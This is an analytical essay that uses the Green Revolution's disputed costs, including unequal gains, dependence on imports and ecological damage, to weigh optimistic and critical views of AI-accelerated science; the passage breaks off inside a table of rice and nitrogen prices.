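# What the Green Revolution's side effects imply for optimism about AI-accelerated science

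## What high-yield agriculture was and why it is compared with AI

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yield crops, with fertiliser and irrigation, through developing countries from the mid-1960s. It started with wheat and rice in Asia and Latin America, and breeders later extended it to maize, sorghum, cassava and other food crops. Breeders had designed the high-yielding varieties (HYVs) to turn more fertiliser and water into grain, and farmers adopted them quickly. According to *Green Revolution*, a 2002 brief from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), HYVs covered about 20 per cent of the wheat land and 30 per cent of the rice land in developing countries by 1970, and about 70 per cent of both by 1990.

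The name dates from a March 1968 speech, *The Green Revolution*, by William Gaud, head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). He contrasted Asia's record harvests with the "Red Revolution" of the Soviets and the "White Revolution" of the Shah of Iran, and thought the harvests might matter as much as the industrial revolution had. Within about two years, officials were also discussing the troubles that came with them. People who argue about AI and science now draw on both the harvests and the troubles.

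### How the new plants worked

Older varieties of rice and wheat were tall and leafy, with weak stems. Only about 30 per cent of the crop was grain and the rest was straw, according to *Manipulating GA-Related Genes for Cereal Crop Improvement*. Fertiliser did not help much, because a plant with plenty of nitrogen grew heavy and toppled over, which agronomists call lodging. A lodged rice plant stops photosynthesising, and its grain rots in the water or rats eat it, so a farmer who paid for fertiliser could end up with less rice than before.

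In the early 1960s Peter Jennings, a breeder at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines, tested whether lodging caused the low yields. *Breeding history* (Hargrove and Coffman, 2006) describes how he propped up tall rice plants with bamboo sticks. The propped plants yielded about as much as varieties that resisted lodging, and they produced more grain when he added nitrogen. Without the sticks, the same varieties yielded less. The tall plants could use the fertiliser, but the extra growth made them fall over.

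A short, stiff stem removes that limit. *Developmental Pathways Are Blueprints for Designing Successful Crops* explains that it also leaves more of the plant's growth for the grain, because less goes into straw. In rice, the shortness comes from a fault in *SD1*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems. In IR8, the best known of the rice HYVs, the gene is missing 383 letters of DNA, so the enzyme does not work and the stem stays short (Wu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026, *Both semi-dwarf and photoperiod-insensitive traits in rice were important*). Short wheats have a different fault, which makes them produce a growth-blocking protein that gibberellin can no longer clear away.

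Many traditional tropical rices flower only when the days shorten, which ties them to one part of the year. IR8 matured early and flowered regardless of day length, so farmers could grow two crops a year, and sometimes three. According to Wu and colleagues, IR8 inherited its insensitivity to day length from its short Taiwanese parent. They found that most modern varieties of *indica* rice, the main tropical type, carry broken copies of both *SD1* and *Hd1*, a gene that controls when the plant flowers.

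All this depended on water, because a second crop usually has to grow through dry months and fertiliser does little for a plant that runs short of water. The new seeds therefore spread in areas with irrigation or good rainfall, and many villages without enough water missed out. IFPRI describes the effect as much more modest in Sub-Saharan Africa, where irrigation was scarce and transport expensive. The seed was also just one part of an expensive package. Gaud told his audience that IR8 cost four times as much to grow as ordinary rice because it needed so much labour and material.

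### Where the seeds came from, and who paid

The Green Revolution began with wheat. In 1946 S. C. Salmon, a geneticist with the American occupation army in Japan, sent seeds of a dwarf wheat called Norin 10 to Orville Vogel at Washington State University. Vogel bred from it and passed seeds with the dwarfing gene to Norman Borlaug, who was working on a Rockefeller Foundation wheat programme in Mexico. *Major genes determining yield-related traits in wheat and barley* notes that Borlaug's wheats were short, resistant to rust, a fungal disease, and insensitive to day length, so they suited a wide range of places. By 1963 they made up 95 per cent of Mexico's wheat crop, and the harvest was six times that of 1944, according to *Will Plant Genome Editing Play a Decisive Role in “Quantum-Leap” Improvements*. The seeds then went to Pakistan, Turkey, Iran and India.

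For rice, the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up IRRI in 1960. Jennings made 38 crosses there in late 1962. The eighth crossed Peta, a tall and vigorous Indonesian rice, with Dee-geo-woo-gen, a dwarf from Taiwan. The first generation was all tall. The second, of about 10,000 plants, had three tall plants for every short one, the ratio a single recessive gene produces. This was good news because a trait that depends on one gene is far easier to breed for. Jennings's colleague Hank Beachell selected 298 of the best plants in the following generation, sowed a row from each, and kept the third plant from row 288, whose descendants became IR8.

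In the dry season of 1966, the agronomist S. K. De Datta tested how IR8 responded to fertiliser. It averaged 9.4 tonnes per hectare, when the average Philippine yield was about one tonne. This comparison somewhat overstates the seed's advantage, because De Datta was looking for the maximum yield under the best possible management, while the one-tonne average came from ordinary farms. More tellingly, as he added nitrogen to side-by-side plots of IR8 and Peta, the yield of IR8 rose and that of Peta fell.

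IR8 rice had chalky grain that broke in the mill and went hard after cooling. IRRI's seed committee knew this but released it in November 1966 because, as Beachell remembered it, "enough rice was more important than grain quality." Anyone could have the seed, and 2,359 Philippine farmers came to the institute by bus, by bicycle and on foot to get some in the second half of 1966. Rice Today's *Changing the world with seeds* records that farmers later grew IR8 under the names Magyaw in Burma and Milagro Filipino in Mexico.

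To show the scale of this system, *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) compares India's whole national rice programme, which was making a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, with IRRI, whose breeders averaged more than 2,500 a year in the early years. The paper also stresses that the research centres put their varieties in the public domain and that the seeds reproduced themselves, so farmers could sell or give them to each other. Neither a patent holder nor a weak government could do much to stop the seeds from spreading.

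The funders had mixed motives. Borlaug (1970) spoke of hunger in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*: "More than half of the population of the world is hungry." Gollin and colleagues add that American officials in the Cold War feared peasant revolutions in Asia and Latin America, and saw rice research as a way to prevent them. Historians still debate how much weight that fear deserves. In a discussion of a major book on American food policy in Asia (Simpson, Foster and colleagues, 2011, *Roundtable Review*), several historians agree that policymakers saw hunger as a possible cause of revolution, but some wanted a clearer account of what anti-communism itself contributed. Some motives were also commercial. For 1969, USAID proposed to lend India $200 million and Pakistan $60 million to buy American fertiliser.

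### Second-order effects and the disputed costs

*Science as Development* (Curry and Lorek, 2024) describes an April 1969 meeting at a Rockefeller Foundation villa in Bellagio, Italy, where the heads of the main aid agencies gathered to plan the next steps. Lowell Hardin, an agricultural economist from the Ford Foundation, spoke there about "second-generation development problems", meaning the problems of marketing, trade and distribution that appear once the worst food shortages are over. He warned that people "left behind" could threaten political stability. The following year Addeke Boerma, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, said in a speech reported by Time that the Green Revolution might end in "a conflagration of violence" unless governments managed it carefully.

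A broader term for what worried them is *second-order effect*, which means a consequence of how people, markets and nature respond to a breakthrough, rather than of the breakthrough itself. A larger rice harvest from a field of IR8 is a first-order effect, and the fall in price when many fields produce more rice is a second-order effect. A second-order effect need not be bad. Evenson and Gollin's *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* found that consumers generally gained from cheaper food, while farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than their prices did. Farmers who could not use the new seeds still had to sell at the lower price.

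Measuring any effect of a technology, first-order or second-order, requires a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without it. India's wheat harvest rose from a previous high of 12 million tonnes in 1964 to over 17 million in 1968, according to Swaminathan in *The Green Revolution*. Gaud himself gave good monsoons some of the credit for the recent harvests, and India had just raised its farm budget by more than a third, so the whole increase can't be credited to the seeds. For the developing world as a whole, Gollin and colleagues estimate that HYVs raised food crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. Measuring the harm requires a counterfactual too. IFPRI complains that critics overstate the problems because they forget to ask how much hunger there would have been without the extra grain.

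The first of three disputed harms is the unequal distribution of gains. Early critics said that owners of large farms gained the most because they had better access to water, fertiliser and credit, and that landlords took advantage by raising rents or pushing tenants out. Defenders replied that the seeds were *scale-neutral*, meaning that they worked as well per hectare on a small farm as on a large one. Both can be right, because small farmers may find it harder to borrow money for fertiliser even if the seeds would grow equally well on their land. IFPRI therefore lists fair credit and secure land rights, along with a scale-neutral package, among the conditions for an equal outcome.

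Even people who gain from a technology may come to rely on something they do not control. By 1968 India was spending the equivalent of a fifth of its foreign exchange earnings on imported fertiliser and the raw materials for it. Lenders also influenced policy. USAID made one of its fertiliser loans to Pakistan conditional on wider distribution by private dealers.

The ecological damage includes polluted rivers, salt in irrigated soil, falling groundwater and the loss of older crop varieties. Few people now deny that this happened. In IRRI's own magazine, Murugaiyan and Concepcion list groundwater depletion and biodiversity loss among the results of relying on intensive inputs. People still disagree about how large the damage was and what caused it. IFPRI partly blames governments that made water and chemicals too cheap. If that is right, farmers could have grown the grain with less damage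 under different policies.

### Why AI invites the comparison

AI-accelerated science is research in which AI systems do work that scientists used to do, or greatly speed it up. In the December 2026 survey *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) describe systems that read the literature, form hypotheses, plan and run experiments, analyse the data and use the results to choose what to try next. On September 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that a system of 950 agents running on its model Claude had made a first discovery in molecular biology. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that some people doubt one of the tools involved should count as the discoverer, because in practice new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools. In physics, OpenAI's *Science*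 page for November 2026 describes how the company's GPT-6 Astra helped to turn an idea into a detailed proof. The idea was a way to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, on a grid of points. The pace differs between fields. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains that a candidate answer in mathematics takes almost no effort to check, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

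In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in the United States and called the technique for breeding it "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it to make a new variety for every locality. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, applied the phrase to machine learning. Economists such as Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, now build the idea into their estimates of productivity. If the parallel holds, AI is more like the institute that could make 2,500 crosses a year than like the IR8 seed. Its side effects would then also be harder to foresee, because a method of inventing can change many industries, whereas a rice variety mainly changes rice growing.

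People have drawn opposite lessons from the Green Revolution. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hoped for "an AI-driven second Green Revolution" that would help poor countries catch up. He expects AI to compress decades of progress into a few years, though he is less sure that it can reduce inequality than that it can invent things. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2020) also wanted "a Green Revolution for AI", but he meant it as a criticism of the industry. He argued that a few large companies were steering AI towards replacing labour, which is of little use to countries where labour is plentiful, while the new crops had come from outside Western companies and mostly under the intellectual leadership of developing countries. The claim about leadership is too strong for IR8, because American foundations paid for it and the team that bred and tested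 it included Americans as well as scientists from Taiwan, India and Japan.

*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), from the UN's development agency (UNDP), instead compares AI to the steam engine and warns of a similar split between rich and poor countries. The farming comparison has the advantage that economists have measured the effects of high-yield agriculture for half a century, often in open disagreement, so we can check which fears and hopes came true. Do those who expect AI to speed up science consider unequal distribution, dependence and ecological damage as well as the benefits? And how large were those harms in farming, compared with what would have happened without the high-yield seeds?

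## The case that faster science brings benefits far larger than its side effects

Of the optimists, Amodei has set out the case in the most detail. His 2024 essay assumes, without defending the assumption, that companies will soon build "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and forecasts what it would achieve in the five to ten years after it is built. In June 2026 he thought it would probably arrive if progress continued at the same rate for another year or two.

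### Why biology might move ten times faster

Amodei thinks that once research has plenty of intelligence, other things will limit its speed, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. He therefore does not expect AI geniuses to transform the world in a week. Cells take time to grow, particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, and nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead. Laws, habits and the physical limits of computing also slow progress. He expects some of these limits to loosen with time, for example if experiments that used to require live animals can be done in a dish.

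He argues that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes more talent would produce many more of them. The same few people tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters, and many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on each other, so many researchers could pursue them at once.

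From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten. He doesn't guess a hundredfold because some experiments have to be done in sequence, and each takes time. Part of his evidence is that the same people keep making discoveries, but that may be because they have the best laboratories and the most money, in which case extra intelligence would add less. Amodei's partial answer is that many of the breakthroughs came from small projects that few people believed in.

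He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, to cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, and perhaps to double the human lifespan to 150 years. He thinks clinical trials would slow this down less than people expect. He blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but says that much of it comes from having to test drugs that barely work, and that better drugs would need less testing. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, for example.

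### The results in mathematics

AI has already begun to accelerate some fields, most clearly mathematics, where researchers do not have to wait for experiments. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by the blogger cpwalker, collects results from the first months of 2026. In February the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude had solved an open graph theory problem he had been working on for several weeks. Claude failed 14 times before it found a construction, and Knuth then wrote the formal proof. The same month, physicists reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had spotted a pattern in the interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had been studying these interactions for 40 years. Daniel Litt, a mathematician long sceptical about AI, wrote that he now expected to lose a bet that AI could not produce a top-tier mathematics paper by 2030.

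Most attempts at that time still failed. Aletheia, a research agent built by Google DeepMind, independently solved four open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, but only 6.5 per cent of the 200 candidate solutions the company analysed were correct in a meaningful sense. AI systems proved much harder results later in 2026, so that figure describes an early stage. Even a low success rate is useful in mathematics, because a wrong proof can be discarded with little loss.

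Few of Amodei's limits apply to mathematics. The results there support his claim that intelligence can greatly speed up research when nothing else is scarce, but they can't test his forecast for biology, which depends on how much intelligence helps despite other shortages.

### Other optimists, and the argument from history

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he predicted that AI would have an effect of "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". In an earlier interview, Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he said that for the next decade or so human experts would still come up with the hypotheses, and AI tools would make those experts perhaps ten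 or a hundred times more efficient.

*AI is transforming science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026) reports that some of the benefits have already arrived. More than 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold's free database, over a third of them in low- and middle-income countries. The Indian government has sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers to help them decide when to plant. The reach is impressive, but these figures don't measure what the researchers discovered or whether the farmers' harvests improved.

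The American government has a far more modest target than the tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects in biology. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to build a shared AI platform from the data and supercomputers of the national laboratories. In June 2026 its director, Darío Gil, said it aims to double the productivity of America's trillion-dollar-a-year research effort within a decade, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). That means growth of about 7 per cent a year, which would be remarkable for a research system.

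OpenAI plans to make the benefits widespread as well as large. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they want to build an automated AI researcher, speed up science and the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AI. They expect AI systems to be doing a significant share of OpenAI's own research by March 2028. The way to reach everyone is to make AI cheap, and OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) explains that more work becomes worth doing when useful intelligence costs less.

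Optimists argue partly from history. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. They admit that its benefits "reached people unevenly", but say that ordinary life improved as access spread and that electricity led to machines and computers nobody had planned for. The Economist's *How artificial intelligence can revolutionise science* is more careful, citing failed predictions from the 1850s that the telegraph would bring world peace and from the 1990s that the internet would reduce inequality. The magazine still takes the hopes for AI in science seriously because new research tools have set off bursts of discovery several times before.

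*Techno-Optimism*, a newsletter essay subtitled "Move fast and save lives", uses the Green Revolution as a precedent. In the 1960s many people expected mass starvation in Asia. The essay credits Borlaug's wheat with preventing it, apart from several famines with political causes. People who judge the Green Revolution today can see polluted rivers and dry wells, but not the famines that did not happen. Optimists worry that people will make the same mistake about AI, slowing it down to avoid visible harms and losing cures that nobody will know they missed. Economists have estimated that a delay in high-yield crops would have caused large losses.

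This is a good argument against delay for its own sake, but a weaker one for disregarding side effects, because the precedents had them too. Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *AI to Fight World Hunger*, are unusual among optimists in listing them. They present AI as the latest in 12,000 years of farming revolutions, and list each revolution's unforeseen consequences next to its achievement. For the Green Revolution, these are environmental degradation and the faster loss of native crop species. For AI, they list unequal access to information, farmers' loss of control over their data, and misuse by "bad actors", but no environmental harm.

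### What the optimists count: who gains

Amodei takes the distribution of AI's benefits more seriously than his critics sometimes allow. He notes that income per head is about $2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and writes that if AI enriched the developed world while doing little for the rest, it would be "a terrible moral failure". He is less confident about preventing this than about inventing cures, because economies are hard to predict and full of human constraints, including corruption, that intelligence alone can't remove.

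Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. The farming record suggests this is ambitious. Farmers adopted high-yield wheat and rice quickly, but after more than twenty years they still had not planted them on all wheat and rice land, and Sub-Saharan Africa gained much less than Asia. Medicine may spread more easily. Amodei points out that health campaigns eradicated smallpox, and that a one-time vaccine is far simpler to distribute than a treatment for every infection.

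He describes a "dream scenario" for incomes in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring Sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, an income per head of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would need the full ten years to approach China's level, even without population growth. He stresses that none of this will happen by default, and says automation may make it harder for poor countries to industrialise at all.

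By June 2026 Amodei was more worried about inequality within rich countries. In 2024 he had expected markets to make new treatments cheap there and voters to demand access, though he already thought inequality of wealth would be harder to solve. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) warns that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", with AI producing rapid growth while replacing much paid work. He proposes better statistics on job losses, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would add a basic income or investment accounts for everyone. He suggests paying for long-term support with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

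OpenAI has made similar proposals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era* (2026) describes its plan for a public wealth fund and a faster safety net, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it also suggested higher capital gains taxes for those at the top. Hassabis leaves open the question of what new economic models would help everyone thrive once scarcity has ended.

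The remedies from Amodei and OpenAI are serious, but most work inside one country. They need a government that can tax the profits, and a country without large AI companies has much less to tax. For developing countries, Amodei offers cooperation on deploying AI and approving drugs, which is much vaguer than wage insurance. The Genesis Mission does not address the question. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) promises to use the computing revolution "for the benefit of our Nation", and the yearly report it requires covers research results, partnerships and the number of users, but not who gains from the discoveries.

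### Who becomes dependent

The optimists say less about dependence, and in places they treat it as useful. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer the benefits of AI to other countries "in exchange for" supporting its strategy. He keeps the idea in the 2026 essay, where the aim is to make staying outside less and less attractive. He insists that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he wants the coalition because he fears that dictatorships with powerful AI could become permanent. Still, a country that gets its medicines and economic advice on these terms depends on the goodwill of those who set them. USAID's fertiliser loan to Pakistan, which came with a condition about private dealers, was a small example of the same arrangement.

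He also worries that the people least able to make good decisions will refuse technology that would help them decide, and fall further behind. He opposes forcing them to use it and expects most to eventually accept it. He does not consider that some might refuse because they don't want to rely on a foreign company, which would be a reasonable motive even if the technology worked perfectly.

Altman and Pachocki address the danger of concentration more directly. They write that a good future can't be one in which a few institutions control most of the capability and most of the gains, and they propose giving everybody access. But a person with a personal AI from OpenAI would still need OpenAI to keep running it at a price they can afford, whereas a farmer who grew IR8 could save some of the harvest and plant it the next year without asking IRRI.

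AlphaFold's database is closer to the seed, because its predicted structures are free and researchers can keep using any they download. But the systems that produce new results increasingly belong to companies. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, concedes that most frontier AI research and AI-enabled science now happens in the private sector, which draws scientists away from universities and national laboratories. cpwalker faults Amodei for leaving out how scientific knowledge is shared and who has access to it. The criticism is fair, because Amodei asks at length whether poor countries will receive the cures but hardly asks whether their scientists will be able to do the research.

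The order that created the Genesis Mission comes close to making dependence a goal. It aims to further "America's technological dominance", and its only sentence about working with other countries directs officials to look for opportunities to collaborate.

### What is used up

Ecology is the largest gap in the optimists' case. They usually list energy and the environment among the benefits. Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, which would make it much cheaper to deal with climate change. Hassabis hopes for new materials and better-run electricity grids, and has written that resources might one day stop limiting human progress. These benefits may be large, but neither man estimates how much electricity or water AI itself would use to achieve them. Manyika mentions AI's energy footprint in his introduction to a collection of essays on AI and science,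 but explains that the collection covers other topics.

When Amodei turns to data centres in 2026, he treats them as a question of price. He thinks AI companies should cover any rise in electricity rates that they cause, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. IFPRI, which complained that water and chemicals were underpriced, would probably approve. The pledge protects other customers' bills but does nothing about emissions or water. OpenAI has likewise said that data centres should "pay their own way". Tech Policy Press called that proposal reasonable but criticised the industry's secrecy about its environmental impact. OpenAI has also asked the American government for faster reviews under the main water, air and environmental planning laws, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout*.

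Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres largely expresses wider economic fears, which is odd in an essay that otherwise defends the public's judgement. Gil has complained that the industry told the AI story badly. Amodei rejects that kind of explanation and argues that people worry about AI because its risks are real. He does not explain why the same people would be wrong about what a data centre would do to their town.

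The harm in farming came mostly from the use of what the breeders had invented, and very little from the breeding itself. The closest parallel in AI-accelerated science would therefore be the effects of new drugs, materials and energy sources. Amodei wants mandatory testing for AI itself, but for the technologies that AI speeds up, he worries more that regulators will hold back progress than that they will miss important risks. A drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he expects a surge of better candidates to overload the system. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting a simulation in place of some animal tests.

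For medicine this is a strong argument, because people die while they wait, and drugmakers would still have to show that a drug works and is safe for the patient. That kind of test would not have revealed much of what went wrong in farming. De Datta's plots showed that IR8 produced more rice, but no field trial could have shown what would happen to the groundwater once millions of farmers were pumping it. Medicine has this type of problem too. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei mentions bacteria that become resistant to treatment in hospitals. An antibiotic can be safe for every patient who takes it and still become less useful to everyone as more people take it. Amodei names energy and materials science as other fields that AI will accelerate, but he develops his argument about regulation only for medicine.

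## The case that side effects can outweigh the gains, and the case that institutions decide

Optimists mostly treat side effects as problems to solve after the benefits arrive, but critics of the Green Revolution thought that would be too late. They argued that new seeds would make unequal villages more unequal, and that farmers were growing the extra grain partly by using up soil and water, a loss nobody counted. Other economists replied that the same seeds could help or harm, depending on who directed the research and what rules governed land, credit and water. People now make both arguments about AI.

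### Why critics expected the seeds to favour landowners

In *India's Green Revolution* (1971), the political scientist Francine Frankel accepted that the farm policy India adopted in 1965 offered a way out of poverty. But she argued that faster growth was also widening disparities and sharpening social tensions, which might eventually undermine political stability in the countryside. This can happen even if nobody becomes poorer, because people can resent a widening gap while their own incomes rise. Other critics went further, according to *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*, and said the new crops would make the rich richer and the poor poorer. Some expected large farmers to buy out small ones and replace labourers with machines.

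The economist Keith Griffin asked why breeders had produced seeds that suited landlords. In *The Political Economy of Agrarian Change* (1974) he distinguished "landlord-biased" from "peasant-biased" research, and he repeated the argument in an interview with Boyce (2011), *Keith Griffin*. The early HYVs suited farmers with good irrigation and enough money to buy fertiliser before the harvest, so they could be scale-neutral and still landlord-biased. Breeders could instead have looked for plants that survived drought, resisted disease or needed less nitrogen, though they could have reduced nitrogen needs only so far, since a bigger harvest takes more nitrogen from the soil. Griffin says that breeders came to accept much of his criticism and changed their priorities.

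Griffin had also seen how people with land and information can capture a benefit intended for others. Working for the World Bank in Morocco, he examined the results of an irrigation project the Bank had financed. The Bank's agreement with the government required a land reform so that most of the benefit would go to the poorest farmers in the area. Large farmers learned of the plan early and bought out their smaller neighbours at the price of dry land, which left ownership more unequal than before. Griffin urged the Bank to insist on the agreement, but the Bank said it was too late. This is one case as he remembered it, and it involved irrigation rather than seeds, but anything that makes land more valuable creates the same opportunity.

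More broadly, Griffin criticized a "peculiar American conceit", the belief that technology can solve deep social and political problems. He argued that people go hungry because they can't afford food, even when there is plenty of it, so the solution is a more equal distribution of income. He separates supply from income too sharply, because the same wage buys more grain when a larger harvest lowers the price.

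### Ecological debts

Vandana Shiva, an Indian environmental activist, gave ecology a much larger place in the argument. Her book *The Violence of the Green Revolution* (1991) is about Punjab, the state that became India's main source of surplus grain. Its sections include "Thirsty Seeds", "Diseased and Dying Soils" and "How the Green Revolution makes Unfair Comparisons", according to the contents list in Third World Network's online bookshop.

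The comparison is unfair partly because of what people count. According to Isis International's *The myth of the miracle seeds*, farmers in Punjab used to grow cereals together with pulses and oilseeds, and the new crops displaced this mixture. Someone who counts only the added wheat misses that loss. Similarly, if a farmer grows more rice by pumping groundwater faster than rain replaces it, the rice counts as income this year, but nobody subtracts the water that will be missing later.

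This argument about accounting is sound and applies to any technology, but it doesn't show how large the uncounted side effects were. A full account would also have to include the land and water that farmers would have needed to grow the same amount of grain with older seeds.

Shiva also blamed the Green Revolution for the violent conflict in Punjab, which is much harder to establish because the conflict also had religious and political causes. GMWatch's *Focus on Asia*, which repeats her case in much the same words, lists the beneficiaries as the agrochemical and petrochemical industries, machinery makers, dam builders and large landowners, but leaves out everyone who bought cheaper grain.

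### More papers without more progress

Critics of AI-accelerated science also object that people are counting the wrong thing. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox". The rate at which scientists publish papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. They expect AI to widen this gap, and compare the push for faster production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

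Nobody can measure scientific progress directly, so the evidence comes from several indirect measures. Of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970, about 90 per cent were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the share had fallen to 50 per cent, either because great discoveries had become rarer or because they took longer to recognise. Citation patterns also suggest that a shrinking share of papers changes the direction of a field, but this measure has obvious flaws, since it rates the AlphaFold paper as not disruptive. On the website AI as Normal Technology, a reader pointed to a paper that attributes the whole trend to a plotting error. The site's writers replied that the finding is preliminary, which is why they present five lines of evidence. They also admit that the evidence is much clearer for progress per researcher or per dollar than for progress as a whole.

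Their explanation is that researchers can read only so much, so when a field publishes more papers, they fall back on the ones everybody already cites and overlook unusual ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding what is easy to count, which makes several small results safer for a career than years of work on a large one. AI makes papers easier to write without giving anybody more time to read them. Researchers who are already famous would then get even more of the attention, much as landowners in Griffin's account got more of the benefit from the seeds.

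Later evidence fits part of this. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research by Evans and his co-authors. They found that scientists who use AI write more papers, receive more citations and win promotion sooner, but that these scientists' work concentrates on a smaller set of popular questions. The link between AI use and career success is only a correlation, and ambitious scientists may have taken up AI sooner.

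Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more mistakes. Even before generative AI, misuse of machine learning had led to errors in over 600 papers across 30 fields. They worry that good predictions can lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding epicycles, or small circles, to the paths of the planets, and their predictions were about as accurate as those of the sun-centred theory. In a recent experiment, a model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity.

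Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that AI could drive people away from a field if it solves problems without helping them understand the answers. As a graduate student, the mathematician William Thurston proved so many important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other people left the field. Interesting questions remained, but newcomers found his results hard to follow and saw less credit to win. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that understanding matters less in fields such as weather forecasting, where people mainly want the result.

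Some researchers fear that AI will repeat the Green Revolution's mistakes in farming itself. If engineers design an advisory system to maximise yield alone, it may recommend more fertiliser or water than the land can sustain, and one error could spread to every farm that uses the system. Smallholders might be the last to benefit. These researchers don't blame technology itself, but they want ecologists and anthropologists to help design the systems, and engineers to test them under close supervision before many farmers rely on them.

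### Whether better models answer the critics

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay answers the wrong claim, because it discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas people like Amodei are forecasting very different systems. The objection is fair, and the 2026 results in mathematics and physics have strengthened it. An essay about faulty code and automated literature reviews is little help in predicting what systems that solve open problems could do for science.

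But only some of the critics' arguments depend on weak models. A better model should make fewer errors, and the worry about epicycles fades if models learn to find explanations as well as predictions. The arguments about attention and understanding become stronger as models improve, because the same readers will have more correct results to read. A model that proved every major theorem in a field could drive mathematicians out of it faster than Thurston did. Knuth wrote the proof for Claude's construction himself, so at least one person understood the result. Mathematicians may not be able to do this for hundreds of such results.

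The successes of early 2026 also count against the idea that AI only helps people who are already established. cpwalker cites a January New Scientist report that amateurs using AI tools had stunned professional mathematicians with their progress on long-standing problems. If this spreads to other fields, a university post will matter less, though amateurs will still need access to the models.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, expects science to repeat the productivity paradox, in which companies bought computers for years before the economic statistics showed much benefit. The "yet" in the title implies that a speedup could come later. A long delay would make Amodei's timetable wrong, but the benefits could still be as large as he expects.

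### How scarcity can steer invention

The institutional position also starts from Griffin's question of why researchers invented these seeds and not others. The agricultural economists Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan answered it with a theory called induced innovation. It holds that researchers use prices to judge which kind of invention would be worth most. They look for ways to grow more on each hectare when land is scarce and expensive, and they invent machines when labour is scarce.

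Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, used the theory to explain the timing of high-yield rice. Population growth was making land scarcer in Asia, while more productive factories in rich countries were making fertiliser cheaper, but the old rice varieties could not make much use of it. Hayami and Ruttan report the price of one kilogram of nitrogen in kilograms of milled rice, and the amount of unmilled rice farmers harvested.

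| Country and period | Rice equal in price to 1 kg of nitrogen (kg) | Rice yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1903–07 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| India, 1955–57 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| India, 1963–65 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| India, 1975–77 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Philippines, 1955–57 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Philippines, 1963–65 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
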